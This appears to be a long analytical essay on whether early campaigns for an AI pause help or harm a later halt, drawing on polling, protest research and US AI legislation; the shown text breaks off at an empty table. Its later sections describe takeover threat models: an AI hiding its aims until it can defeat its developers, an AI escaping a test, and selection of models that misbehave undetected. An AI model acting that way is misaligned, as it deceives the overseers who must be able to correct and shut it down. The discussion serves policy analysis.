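The weather studies suggest that people can tolerate many false alarms. But about a quarter of tornado warnings come true, and nobody doubts that tornadoes exist, even after a false alarm. Many people doubt that AI could take control from humans, and they have never seen it happen. If a year passes without it happening, their doubt can grow.

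The public can also check weather warnings for itself. Residents of South Carolina could follow a storm's path on television and compare it with what officials said. People checking a warning about AI often have to rely on the companies that build it, or on specialists who disagree with each other. They may suspect the companies of exaggerating the power of their products, while the National Weather Service has no similar motive to exaggerate.

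Another difference is that most weather warnings come from one official body with a measurable record. Warnings about AI come from scientists, company executives and protesters, and listeners may not judge each source on its own record. A careful researcher can lose credibility because of a reckless prediction by someone who favours the same policy.

For these reasons, failed warnings about AI may do more harm than failed tornado warnings. Even a small effect could matter. In the break-even model, if a call for a pause will probably fail, lowering the chance of a late pause by about a percentage point or less is enough to outweigh the call's expected benefit. None of the weather studies could rule out an effect that small.

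Staying silent is risky too. Lim and colleagues cite a study by Joseph Ripberger and others which found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service. An AI expert who privately expected a disaster but said nothing until it happened could not expect much trust afterwards.

### GPT-2 and the memory of a warning

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 may be the best-known supposed false alarm about AI. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model, which could write fairly convincing passages of text. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or generate spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

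OpenAI used the delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model to study harms more ordinary than an AI takeover, which it had not warned about. Nine months passed without apparent harm, but the full model was unavailable for most of that time, so this could not show that OpenAI's fears were baseless. People who think AI researchers raise false alarms still often cite GPT-2 as the model that was supposedly too dangerous to release. Anyone who remembers only that OpenAI withheld a harmless model will trust its later warnings less.

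The episode did not stop people from listening to OpenAI. In May 2023, the US Senate invited Sam Altman to testify about the risks of AI, and later that month he signed the statement on extinction. By then ChatGPT had made AI much more impressive, and that may have mattered more to listeners than an old argument about GPT-2. A new capability can revive interest in a danger even if the people warning about it have a poor reputation.

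### What the 2023 letter did to its signers' reputations

The 2023 letter is a better test, because it called for a pause that didn't happen. Companies went on to train much stronger models, and no catastrophe followed in the next few years. In late 2024, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, said at a public event that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem". He thought people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because new systems kept coming out and the world hadn't ended.

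The letter did not predict that the world would end by any particular date, or that GPT-4 was an immediate danger. Many signers were not thinking mainly about extinction. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned 37 signers for *Why They're Worried* (2023), a course paper that was not peer reviewed. They drew on early signers, so their sample may not represent everyone who signed.

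The students reported in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that many of the signers neither expected nor advocated a pause. They wanted to give developers an excuse to slow down, push regulators to act faster or correct the public's understanding of AI. All of them thought companies were releasing powerful models too quickly and with too little testing, and many worried about misinformation, lost jobs and the power of large technology firms.

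The letter failed less clearly at these aims than at securing a pause. A year without a disaster does not show that AI systems were being tested well. But the signers had called for a six-month pause, and the public had no way of knowing that many of them did not want one, so critics had good reason to take the demand literally.

Nobody appears to have surveyed the same people before and after the letter to see whether they trusted its signers less. As a rough indication, the *Statement on Superintelligence* made a stronger demand in 2025 and still attracted far more signatures than the letter had after a year, so the letter evidently did not put off people already inclined to sign such petitions. Signatures are weak evidence of what legislators or undecided voters think, and those groups matter more for a later halt. The incidents of 2026 that bore out some earlier warnings may also have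 restored any credibility the signers had lost.

### Demands that sound like predictions

After Roose's remark, one writer sympathetic to AI safety looked for failed predictions. The writer found none in the articles and posts that accused advocates of crying wolf, then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false. No reply met the writer's standard. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them probably agreed with the writer already, so the search could easily have missed some failed predictions.

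It did turn up proposals that look much too strict in hindsight. In 2023, a policy group called The Future Society recommended requiring safeguards for a class of models starting at 10²³ arithmetic operations in training. Developers had already released models above that level without disaster. Someone also claimed that the protest group StopAI had once warned of extinction from any model above that level and demanded that companies delete all such models, but the writer could not confirm this.

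The writer insisted that asking for rules at a given level is different from predicting a catastrophe there. This is true, and people likewise buy insurance against fires they don't expect. But early calls for a pause can damage campaigners' credibility even if they contain no forecast. If campaigners ask the whole industry to stop at GPT-4, a legislator will reasonably infer that they think the next model is risky enough to justify stopping. When several later models appear and nothing terrible happens, the legislator may, with some justification, trust the campaigners less.

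Roose's critics and defenders also argued about whether AI was just the latest technology to frighten people. At the same event, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. In fact, Victorian doctors feared that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, not that it could cause human extinction. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a giant physics experiment, began operating in 2008, a man sued to stop it because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists overwhelmingly said it was safe. AI is unusual because many leading experts share the fear. They could still be wrong, but past panics among people who knew little about a technology are poor evidence that they are.

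The writer recommended that advocates stress their uncertainty and present strict policies as protection against a possible disaster. A commenter replied that hedged language rarely produces urgent political action. The commenter thought that overconfidence mainly damages credibility with technical experts, and that these experts matter less than the public and policymakers. Another commenter put the chance of doom at about 90% and was willing to look foolish if humanity survived.

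These replies make sense for someone who expects only one chance to be heard, but they are a poor guide for anyone who may need to persuade the same legislators again in five years. In the earlier example, a year in which the predicted event doesn't happen damages the credibility of someone who gave it a 90% chance far more than that of someone who gave it 10%. The writer accepted that even careful advocates would have cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within about ten years.

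### The cost of hiding what one wants

Some people who think AI development should stop ask for less in public because they fear that an extreme demand would discredit them. Connor Leahy, who heads the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author called Gabe objected to this in a forum post. They had spoken to investors, politicians and members of the AI safety community, and said that too many of them privately wanted progress towards AGI to stop but publicly supported only what they considered feasible, such as responsible scaling policies.

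Leahy and Gabe called this lying, because it predictably leads listeners to believe something false. They also thought it was a bad strategy, because when well-known experts sound comfortable with continued development, politicians conclude that only a small minority wants to stop, and anyone who openly calls for a stop looks more extreme. Each person who keeps quiet makes it harder for the next one to speak. Leahy and Gabe reported that people had often told them they were in the minority, and that AI companies used this against them.

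Experts who save the demand for a pause until later avoid raising a false alarm, but they may lose trust for having hidden their views. Suppose an expert spends five years telling officials that developers can continue safely under the right rules, while privately believing that they should stop. When the expert finally asks for a halt, the officials will want to know what has changed. If the expert admits to having wanted a halt all along, they may wonder what else the expert has concealed.

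One commenter on the post thought that gaps between what executives believe and what they tell legislators encourage people to dismiss the whole subject as marketing. The commenter's example was Altman's appearance before the Senate in May 2023. A senator quoted Altman's earlier claim that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then asked about jobs, and Altman talked about jobs too. When pressed on his worst fear, he said that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world", without mentioning extinction.

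Other commenters thought Leahy and Gabe had gone too far. One pointed out that somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. Another, who had worked on animal advocacy, said social movements would have achieved little if they had refused to compromise. A third worried that people who sincerely opposed a stop would be accused of hiding their real views. Leahy and Gabe gave no figures for how many experts privately agreed with them, so readers cannot tell how much of the silence they complained about came from disagreement.

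Karnofsky's 2023 essay shows that an advocate can ask for something modest while being candid about wanting more. He argued for responsible scaling policies and openly said he would prefer an immediate global pause. Someone who favours a late pause can likewise say now that they expect to ask for one, and under what conditions. They would lose some of the goodwill that a purely moderate reputation brings, but nobody could later accuse them of hiding the demand.

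## Whether early demands strengthen the opposition

Bostrom thinks a campaign for a pause could backfire by, among other things, provoking opponents to organise. Those opponents may still be organised when someone later asks for a halt. Campaigners reply that an industry with so much to lose would organise whatever they said. Deciding between these views requires knowing what the opponents were reacting to, as well as how strong they have become.

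### How a demand can create opposition

A pause would put most of its immediate costs on a few companies and their investors, while everyone would share any safety it brought. A company that could lose billions of dollars has good reason to spend millions on preventing a pause, but few voters would gain enough individually to spend much time or money supporting one. Once a company has hired staff and made allies in government, keeping them is easier than finding them was.

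Concentrated costs are one motive for policy backlash, which the political scientist Eric Patashnik (2022) defines in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* as widely noticed resistance to an actual or attempted change in policy. A failed call for a pause could therefore cause a backlash. Patashnik's earlier article *Limiting Policy Backlash* used a narrower definition, in which people mobilise while a policy is being enacted or afterwards.

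Patashnik also explains why the losers of a policy fight keep fighting in a polarised country, where the next government may undo what the last one did. But threatened groups don't always react, because they need the means to organise as well as a motive. Backlashes also usually involve both ordinary people and political leaders. AI companies have the means and the motive, though they may still need allies among voters.

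To see how common backlash had become, Patashnik coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019 that used the word "backlash" about domestic issues. The count peaked at 171 articles in 1964, when most of the conflict was over civil rights. It reached 102 in 2017, and by then backlash had spread to health care, trade and immigration. Newspapers seldom report that a policy provoked no backlash, so the count doesn't measure how likely a particular demand is to provoke one.

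In 2009 the Canadian province of Ontario adopted a clean-energy law that did not let communities refuse wind turbines. Wind speed largely determined which places got turbines, so Leah Stokes could compare those places with otherwise similar ones. Stokes (2015) estimates in *Governments who push popular climate policies can be punished* that the provincial governing party lost between 4% and 10% of its vote share where there were turbines. Voters did not punish the federal government, which was not responsible for the law. The politicians behind the policy lost votes because a small group of residents was angry about it, even though it was generally popular.

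The party lost less support where developers had only proposed turbines than where they had built them. This suggests that demanding a pause would provoke less opposition than imposing one. The difference could be larger for AI, because Ontario's proposals were backed by a law, whereas a petition that governments will probably ignore is little threat to anyone. In the United States, however, wind farms seem to have helped Democratic candidates, and incumbents on average neither gained nor lost votes.

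Public opinion can also turn against a policy when nobody organises against it. In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is cold and stops once it is warm. In his model,

R = P* − P,

where P* is the amount of a policy that people want, P is the amount they have, and R is how much more they want. When American defence spending rose, for example, people became less keen on raising it further.

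Suppose voters want restrictions on AI at level 6 on a scale of 0 to 10, and the current level is 2, so they want four points more. If a pause raises the level to 8, the same voters want two points less, although their ideal has not changed. When the pause ends and the level drops back to 2, they want four points more again. The model therefore predicts that people will tire of a pause while it lasts and want more restrictions again afterwards. A second pause has better prospects under this model than it would if the first had used up part of a fixed supply of public willingness.

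A failed demand leaves policy where it was, so in this model it should not reduce support. But the model takes P*, the amount of restriction people want, as given. Bostrom and Davidson fear that a pause could seem pointless and lead people to conclude that they want less restriction than they had thought. P* would then fall, and support would not recover when the pause ended.

### Radical demands and moderate groups

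Some campaigners argue that a radical demand helps moderates by making them look reasonable in comparison. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. In a negative one, the public's dislike of the radicals extends to the moderates.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested both possibilities, one on animal rights with 1,116 participants and one on climate change with 1,656. Participants first read about a group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied, then about a moderate group that was always the same. In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to eating animals, and its members either marched peacefully or did things like dousing meat trucks with blood.

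In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics by the first group raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. In the climate experiment, they raised it from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical aims did not significantly change support for the moderate group in either experiment.

Stopping AI development is a radical aim, and most people who demand it do so peacefully. On this evidence, their demand should neither help nor harm people who ask for something milder, such as safety audits. It would probably reduce support for the campaigners themselves. Average support for the first animal rights group was 4.46 when its aims were moderate and 2.53 when they were radical. This loss may matter more to the chance of a later halt than any effect on moderates, because a halt is itself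 a radical demand. Even if the campaign made people more favourable to audits, that would not make them more favourable to a halt.

The researchers acknowledge that their experiments may have made a positive effect easier to find. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes the contrast more noticeable, and no opponent tried to persuade them that the groups were really the same.

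The journal article *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) examines a real protest. In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab commissioned surveys of the same people before and after, and 1,415 answered both times. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to gain more sympathy for Friends of the Earth.

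A United Nations climate summit at the same time may explain part of the rise. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies. The estimated association was slightly negative, but this could be due to chance. There were also weak signs of polarisation, with sceptics becoming less supportive of climate policies and sympathisers more supportive. A movement could gain members for its moderate organisations in this way without gaining votes for its policies.

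*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that Just Stop Oil's three-year campaign was unpopular but did its cause little lasting damage. Only 16% of the public viewed the group favourably, but concern about climate change hardly changed. In a survey of 250 people, just 17 could state the group's demand, an end to new oil and gas licences, with reasonable accuracy.

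Opinion turned against a ban on new licences in summer 2023, mainly among Conservative voters, but had turned back by February 2025. The Conservative government was promoting new licences at the time, and a minister called the opposition Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". The researchers think the government's arguments, rather than the protests, moved these voters. Under Wlezien's thermostat model, voters should instead have wanted fewer licences as the government issued more. Despite the attempt to tie a moderate party to an unpopular group, Labour won the next election.

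*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from Germany. It examined how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, related to support for the more moderate Fridays for Future. A short burst of Last Generation coverage was associated with more support for Fridays for Future in the articles and in comments at left-leaning outlets, but with less in comments at right-leaning ones. The gains did not appear over longer periods. The lower support in comments at right-leaning outlets matters for an AI campaign that wants backing from both parties, because a law that depends on one party may not survive the next election.

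*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which extreme tactics lowered support for the cause itself because people identified less with the movement. Its definition of extreme tactics includes blocking traffic, damaging property and using inflammatory rhetoric. Pause campaigners who march peacefully avoid the first two, but they could easily slip into inflammatory rhetoric when they accuse companies of risking everyone's lives.

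### Leicht's case against demanding a pause

A radical demand can make a moderate version look reasonable only if somebody is proposing one. In *Press Play To Continue*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that nobody was proposing one when Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data centre construction. He says moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the whole premise within hours, using labels like "idiocy" and "China First". He expects other legislators to condemn a pause as an easy way to show that their own proposals are not hostile to technology. If moderates borrow anything from the campaign, he thinks it will be the popular complaint about lost jobs, without the concern about catastrophe.

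Leicht also objects to the kind of pause that a successful campaign might produce. A pause could probably pass Congress only with support from left-wing and right-wing populists who worry about jobs, data centres and the power of technology companies. Safety advocates would be among the weakest members of this coalition. Politicians facing an election would enact the popular part, a domestic moratorium, and postpone the treaty. Chips, money and researchers would then move abroad, to countries whose voters might have no say over them. Karnofsky had feared a partial pause of this kind, and Leicht gives a reason why legislators might choose one even if campaigners had asked for something better.

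Leicht's objection that the campaign for a pause lacks a moderate counterpart looks weaker now that Amodei and Altman have called for pacing, a milder remedy for the same worry that roughly fills that role. But Amodei also rejects a pause, much as Leicht predicted moderates would. The demand for a pause may have made pacing look reasonable, or it may have given moderates something to condemn. The July attack on Hugging Face might have led to calls for pacing even if nobody had ever campaigned for a pause.

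Leicht would rather start with rules on transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, then build up independent assessment of AI companies, and only then write laws to fix the problems the assessors find. He worries that hasty fights over a pause will drag this work into presidential politics. Campaigners for a pause could therefore damage laws that other people wrote and that would not pause AI development.

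### California's SB 1047 and the laws after it

The first big fight over a US law on catastrophic AI risk was about a bill that did not include a pause. SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely, and not release one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction risk from AI in 2023.

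OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several of California's Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Critics said it would burden people who publish open models and drive research out of the state. In August, legislators dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

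Companies had enough financial reason to fight SB 1047 because they faced new legal duties and possible lawsuits, and Newsom objected to what the bill said. But the earlier campaign for a pause probably gave the bill's opponents some of their language and energy. In October 2023, seven months after the letter calling for a pause, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that people would die if AI were slowed, and he named "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress. When SB 1047 was introduced, its opponents already had a story about doomsayers who wanted to stop technology, and they applied it to the bill even though it let companies continue developing AI.

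The effort continued after Newsom's veto. He asked a group of experts to recommend an approach, and their report shaped Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. State legislator Alex Bores's RAISE Act followed a similar course in New York. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down to something close to California's law before signing it that December.

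This sequence could be explained by countermobilisation, with organised opponents weakening both laws, or by a radical flank effect, with SB 1047 making SB 53 look mild enough to sign. Either way, it is evidence against the idea that one failed demand prevents action on a subject for years. It is weaker evidence about a failed demand for a pause, because SB 1047 passed both houses before the governor vetoed it, while no legislature came close to adopting the pause that the 2023 letter requested.

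### The attempt to block state laws

Opponents of regulation next tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Politicians had called it a "moratorium", and some websites now wrongly describe the vote as one against pausing AI. The senators were voting to let states keep regulating AI, and they took no position on whether companies should stop training new models.

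Leicht points out that the coalition against the ban held together because it only had to block a proposal. A coalition for a pause would have to agree on rules, so the 99 votes are weak evidence of how many senators might support a pause.

Those who wanted to override the states kept trying after the defeat, as Patashnik's account of determined losers would predict. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that called for federal law to override state AI laws, as Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports. The state laws covered subjects such as faked images and automated hiring as well as catastrophic risk. Companies that operate nationwide would have disliked complying with dozens of different rules even if nobody had warned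 about extinction.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The industry's main election fund, Leading the Future, began in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote. It is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network copied Fairshake, a committee the cryptocurrency industry had used to reward its friends and punish its critics. Its largest donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

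Leading the Future asks for a national framework for AI instead of a patchwork of state laws, according to one of its strategists, quoted in Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Leading the Future's non-profit arm urged Congress to adopt the White House framework, Common Dreams reports. The group's first major target was Bores, who was running for Congress in New York. On the other side, Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight. The amounts raised in the table come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the other figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

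| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal rules that override the states | Stricter oversight |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spent on Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, many in safe seats, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

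Advocates of regulation also organised and outspent the network they were fighting. Bores lost in June, although the group supporting him had spent nearly twice as much as the one attacking him. Wiener won his House race in November with help from Public First.

The opposition has lost some fights but stayed organised. Leading the Future did badly in the contests where its money might have made a difference. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who then lost a Senate race in strongly Republican South Carolina. Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million donation in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. An Intercept analysis of official filings, cited by HR NEWS, found that the two biggest AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and then largely stopped. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending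 had gone to contested races in the general election. But Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028, UA.News reports in *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

The founders of Leading the Future appear to have been responding to state regulation. They started it soon after Congress failed to block state laws, they ask for a national framework, and they first targeted the legislator who wrote a state law requiring companies to publish safety plans. Advocates who had never mentioned a pause would have faced much the same political committees once they asked for such plans. Some of the legislators who wrote these laws may have acted because of early warnings about AI, including the 2023 letter, so calls for a pause could have contributed indirectly. Even so, campaigners would have gained little by keeping quiet about a pause to avoid provoking the industry.

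The industry has already organised, so the risk of provoking it is smaller now than in 2023, but some risk remains. A pause bill with a real chance of passing would threaten AI companies far more than a disclosure law, and $125 million is a small sum to them. NDTV Profit reports that Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections. The committees formed to fight state laws would also give opponents of a halt a donor list and experienced staff from the start.

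### What the public wants, and how much it cares

Polls have found broad support for slowing AI since the first big letter calling for a pause. On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the letter appeared, YouGov polled 20,810 American adults, and about 69% supported "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". When Gallup asked just over 3,000 adults in the spring of 2025 to choose between rules and speed, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

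The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. A combined 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed or should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, and respondents had little reason to think about what they would give up under a ban.

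In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections, cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. These surveys asked different questions, so they cannot show whether support for a pause has grown. Nothing in them suggests that the failed call of 2023 turned the public against restrictions. Wlezien's model predicts roughly this result when policy has hardly changed.

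How much people care is less clear. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports exit polling in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. HR NEWS wrote just before the election that AI did not yet rank high among the issues that decide votes. Both can be true, because a voter can call several issues major factors and rank AI below the others. The exit poll also combined AI and data centres in one question. Much of the anger about data centres comes from rising electricity bills, and voters who are angry about their bills may have no opinion about whether companies should train a more capable model.

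Stokes found that a determined minority can punish politicians for a policy that most people support. Supporters of a pause are in a similar position if most voters agree with them but choose candidates for other reasons, while a few donors care intensely. Another five points in the polls would do little to change this. Making the issue matter more to people who already agree would do more, but companies also have the most reason to fight a pause that voters care about.

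## Whether a clear danger signal will come, and whether it would be acted on

People who would save a pause for later often count on a frightening event to make voters and governments demand one. The event would have to come before AI was out of control, and people would have to recognise it and act on it in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first groups to study the danger of superhuman AI. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay linked in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), he predicted that no unmistakable sign would come before AGI itself.

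Yudkowsky was answering people who wanted to put off safety research until AGI was closer. His argument is a bigger problem for putting off a pause, because a researcher can start work alone, but a government that orders a pause needs many other people to agree that the time has come.

### What a fire alarm does

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, 75% of students who were alone reacted, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

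Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each student glances at the others to see whether they are worried, but the others are trying to look calm too. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it gives people common knowledge, the term philosophers and economists use when everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. People can then leave without looking foolish.

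He suggests that people check what is holding them back by imagining that everyone on Earth thought there was a 50% chance of AGI within a certain number of years and agreed on the right policy for that situation. If someone would then support the policy comfortably, their present doubts are probably about what other people will think, and better evidence about AI may not remove them.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood. Governments could likewise choose a somewhat arbitrary event in advance and rehearse their response to it. Yudkowsky's argument is weaker against such a signal, because the signal doesn't have to be convincing in itself. But the plan would fail if someone rewrote the rule when the event happened, as Anthropic did with some of its thresholds.

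### Why experts misjudge how close a technology is

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks people call a technology distant when they can't see how to build it. They feel the same way whether it is fifty years away or two, so their confidence is very weak evidence of how far away it is.

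Most experts are also poorly placed to judge how close AGI is. A breakthrough comes when the best-informed people in a field are ready, and others may not know what those people know. Even engineers on the leading project can be misled by how hard their work feels, because employers pay them to do whatever is still difficult. Researchers who judge the distance to AGI by the difficulty of their current work also overlook how much their tools will improve. In 2017 Yudkowsky estimated that one student could do in a week anything that the whole field could have done with neural networks five years earlier.

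At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Most of them had just agreed that AGI was far away, but only two answered. One predicted that AI would not reach 80% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored between 50% and 60%. Within months, a paper reported about 70%, still short of 80% but much closer to it.

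The forecasts in Katja Grace's survey of 352 researchers also seemed like guesswork. Her team asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 44 years. They asked another group the same question about every occupation, and the figure was 121 years, so the change in wording moved the forecast by 77 years. A commenter suggested that the second group gave later dates because they had already answered questions about several individual jobs and wanted to be consistent.

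Another commenter compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The average wait is 20 rolls, however many have already failed, so even someone who understands the die perfectly will expect to wait 20 more rolls just before rolling the 1. If AGI depends on an insight that is equally likely to come in any year, good forecasters will never see it getting closer. Their estimates of the remaining time can shrink only if progress comes in steps they can observe.

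Yudkowsky chose examples in which experts were too pessimistic. He could also have included fusion power, which has taken much longer than its supporters hoped. The history of nuclear weapons also shows that governments can act without an alarm. In August 1939, the same year as Fermi's doubts, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible, and the US government soon began to fund research. But Roosevelt could start a small programme without persuading the public or America's rivals, whereas a president who wanted to pause AI would probably need to persuade both.

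### Why each advance gets explained away

Some people had expected that beating the world chess champion would require progress towards AGI. When IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a computer could play chess using narrow methods that were useless for much else. Yudkowsky thinks this will keep happening, because the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones that people had thought were harder than they are. Sceptics who say that a task turned out to be easier than it looked will therefore often be right.

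He thought AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, was different because its methods were more general. But he couldn't prove that it meant AGI was ten years away, and anyone could reply that Go had been easy too. The FAQ page *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists other supposed signs of AGI, including passing the Turing test, making art and driving cars, and notes that AI has done these things without most people concluding that AGI was imminent.

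Sceptics could discount a claim from November 2026 in the same way. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, while working with Claude. Nobody had verified the proof when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was apparently reacting to the claim when he wrote, "Superintelligence is arriving." Even if the proof is correct, a sceptic can say that the mathematician supplied the important ideas, or that AI does unusually well in a subject where it can check its own answers.

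Several heads of major AI laboratories now say they are worried about human extinction, although Yudkowsky predicted that laboratory heads would keep publishing articles against such worry until the very end. Their statements have made it much easier to take the danger seriously without looking foolish. The laboratory heads still disagree about how close the danger is and what to do about it.

### Whether smaller incidents would come first

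Many people who want to wait are hoping for a warning shot. An older view, associated with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, is that AI would instead go from seeming fine to being beyond human control with little in between. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that gradual progress and uneven abilities make this older view less likely. For example, an AI system might be good enough at hacking to escape from a test but too poor at planning to avoid getting caught.

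The main reason to doubt that a clear danger signal will come is what Bostrom called a treacherous turn. An AI that understood its situation and had aims its developers would not allow would behave well for as long as they could still switch it off, and would act against them only when it expected to win. The incidents that people see would then come from systems too weak or too clumsy to hide their aims, and a long period without incidents would be very weak evidence of safety. Correcting bad behaviour might make this worse, because if developers retrain every model they catch, the models that still misbehave will be the ones they haven't caught.

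For there to be no warning at all, however, every dangerous system would have to wait until it could succeed, including early ones with poor judgement. That seems unlikely when companies run thousands of agents at once. The treacherous turn is a better reason not to be reassured by a lack of late warnings than to expect no early ones.

People may also disagree about whether an incident was a warning at all. The writer Gwern, discussing the hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation" (quoted in a comment on Holly Elmore's essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*). Because nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, one person can see proof of danger where another sees a minor, easily fixed bug.

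Elmore's own experience illustrates the preparation she thinks others lack. When she first saw a computer talk, she knew immediately that AI more capable than humans would arrive in her lifetime, because she had already spent years thinking about what a talking computer would mean. She says earlier warning shots failed partly because even experts disagreed about what was happening. This is partly why she wants people to already know about the idea of a pause when an incident occurs.

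Some people have proposed deciding in advance what would count as a warning. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni suggested watching for "canaries", advances that would warn of human-level AI. A reply in *New article from Oren Etzioni* objects that this helps only if plenty of time passes between the canaries and the danger. A contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* would be convinced by an AI that had impressive technical abilities and was subverting security in a way that only an attempt to escape could explain. The contributor warns, however, that a model able to do this might already have caused a catastrophe in some other way.

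Even a convincing incident might not change policy much. Nate Soares of MIRI argued this in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* by comparing AI with pandemics. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet the US government kept funding research that he thought could start another pandemic. President Trump restricted funding for some of it in May 2025, about five years after COVID-19 began to spread. Five years could be soon enough to reduce the risk of the next pandemic, but it would be too slow for an AI pause that has to begin within weeks.

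### What became public in 2026, and when

The attack on Hugging Face is the closest incident yet to what supporters of waiting had in mind. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the attack and the disclosures that followed. The timeline also draws on Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* and on METR's published investigation.

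| When | What people outside the companies learned |
|---|---|
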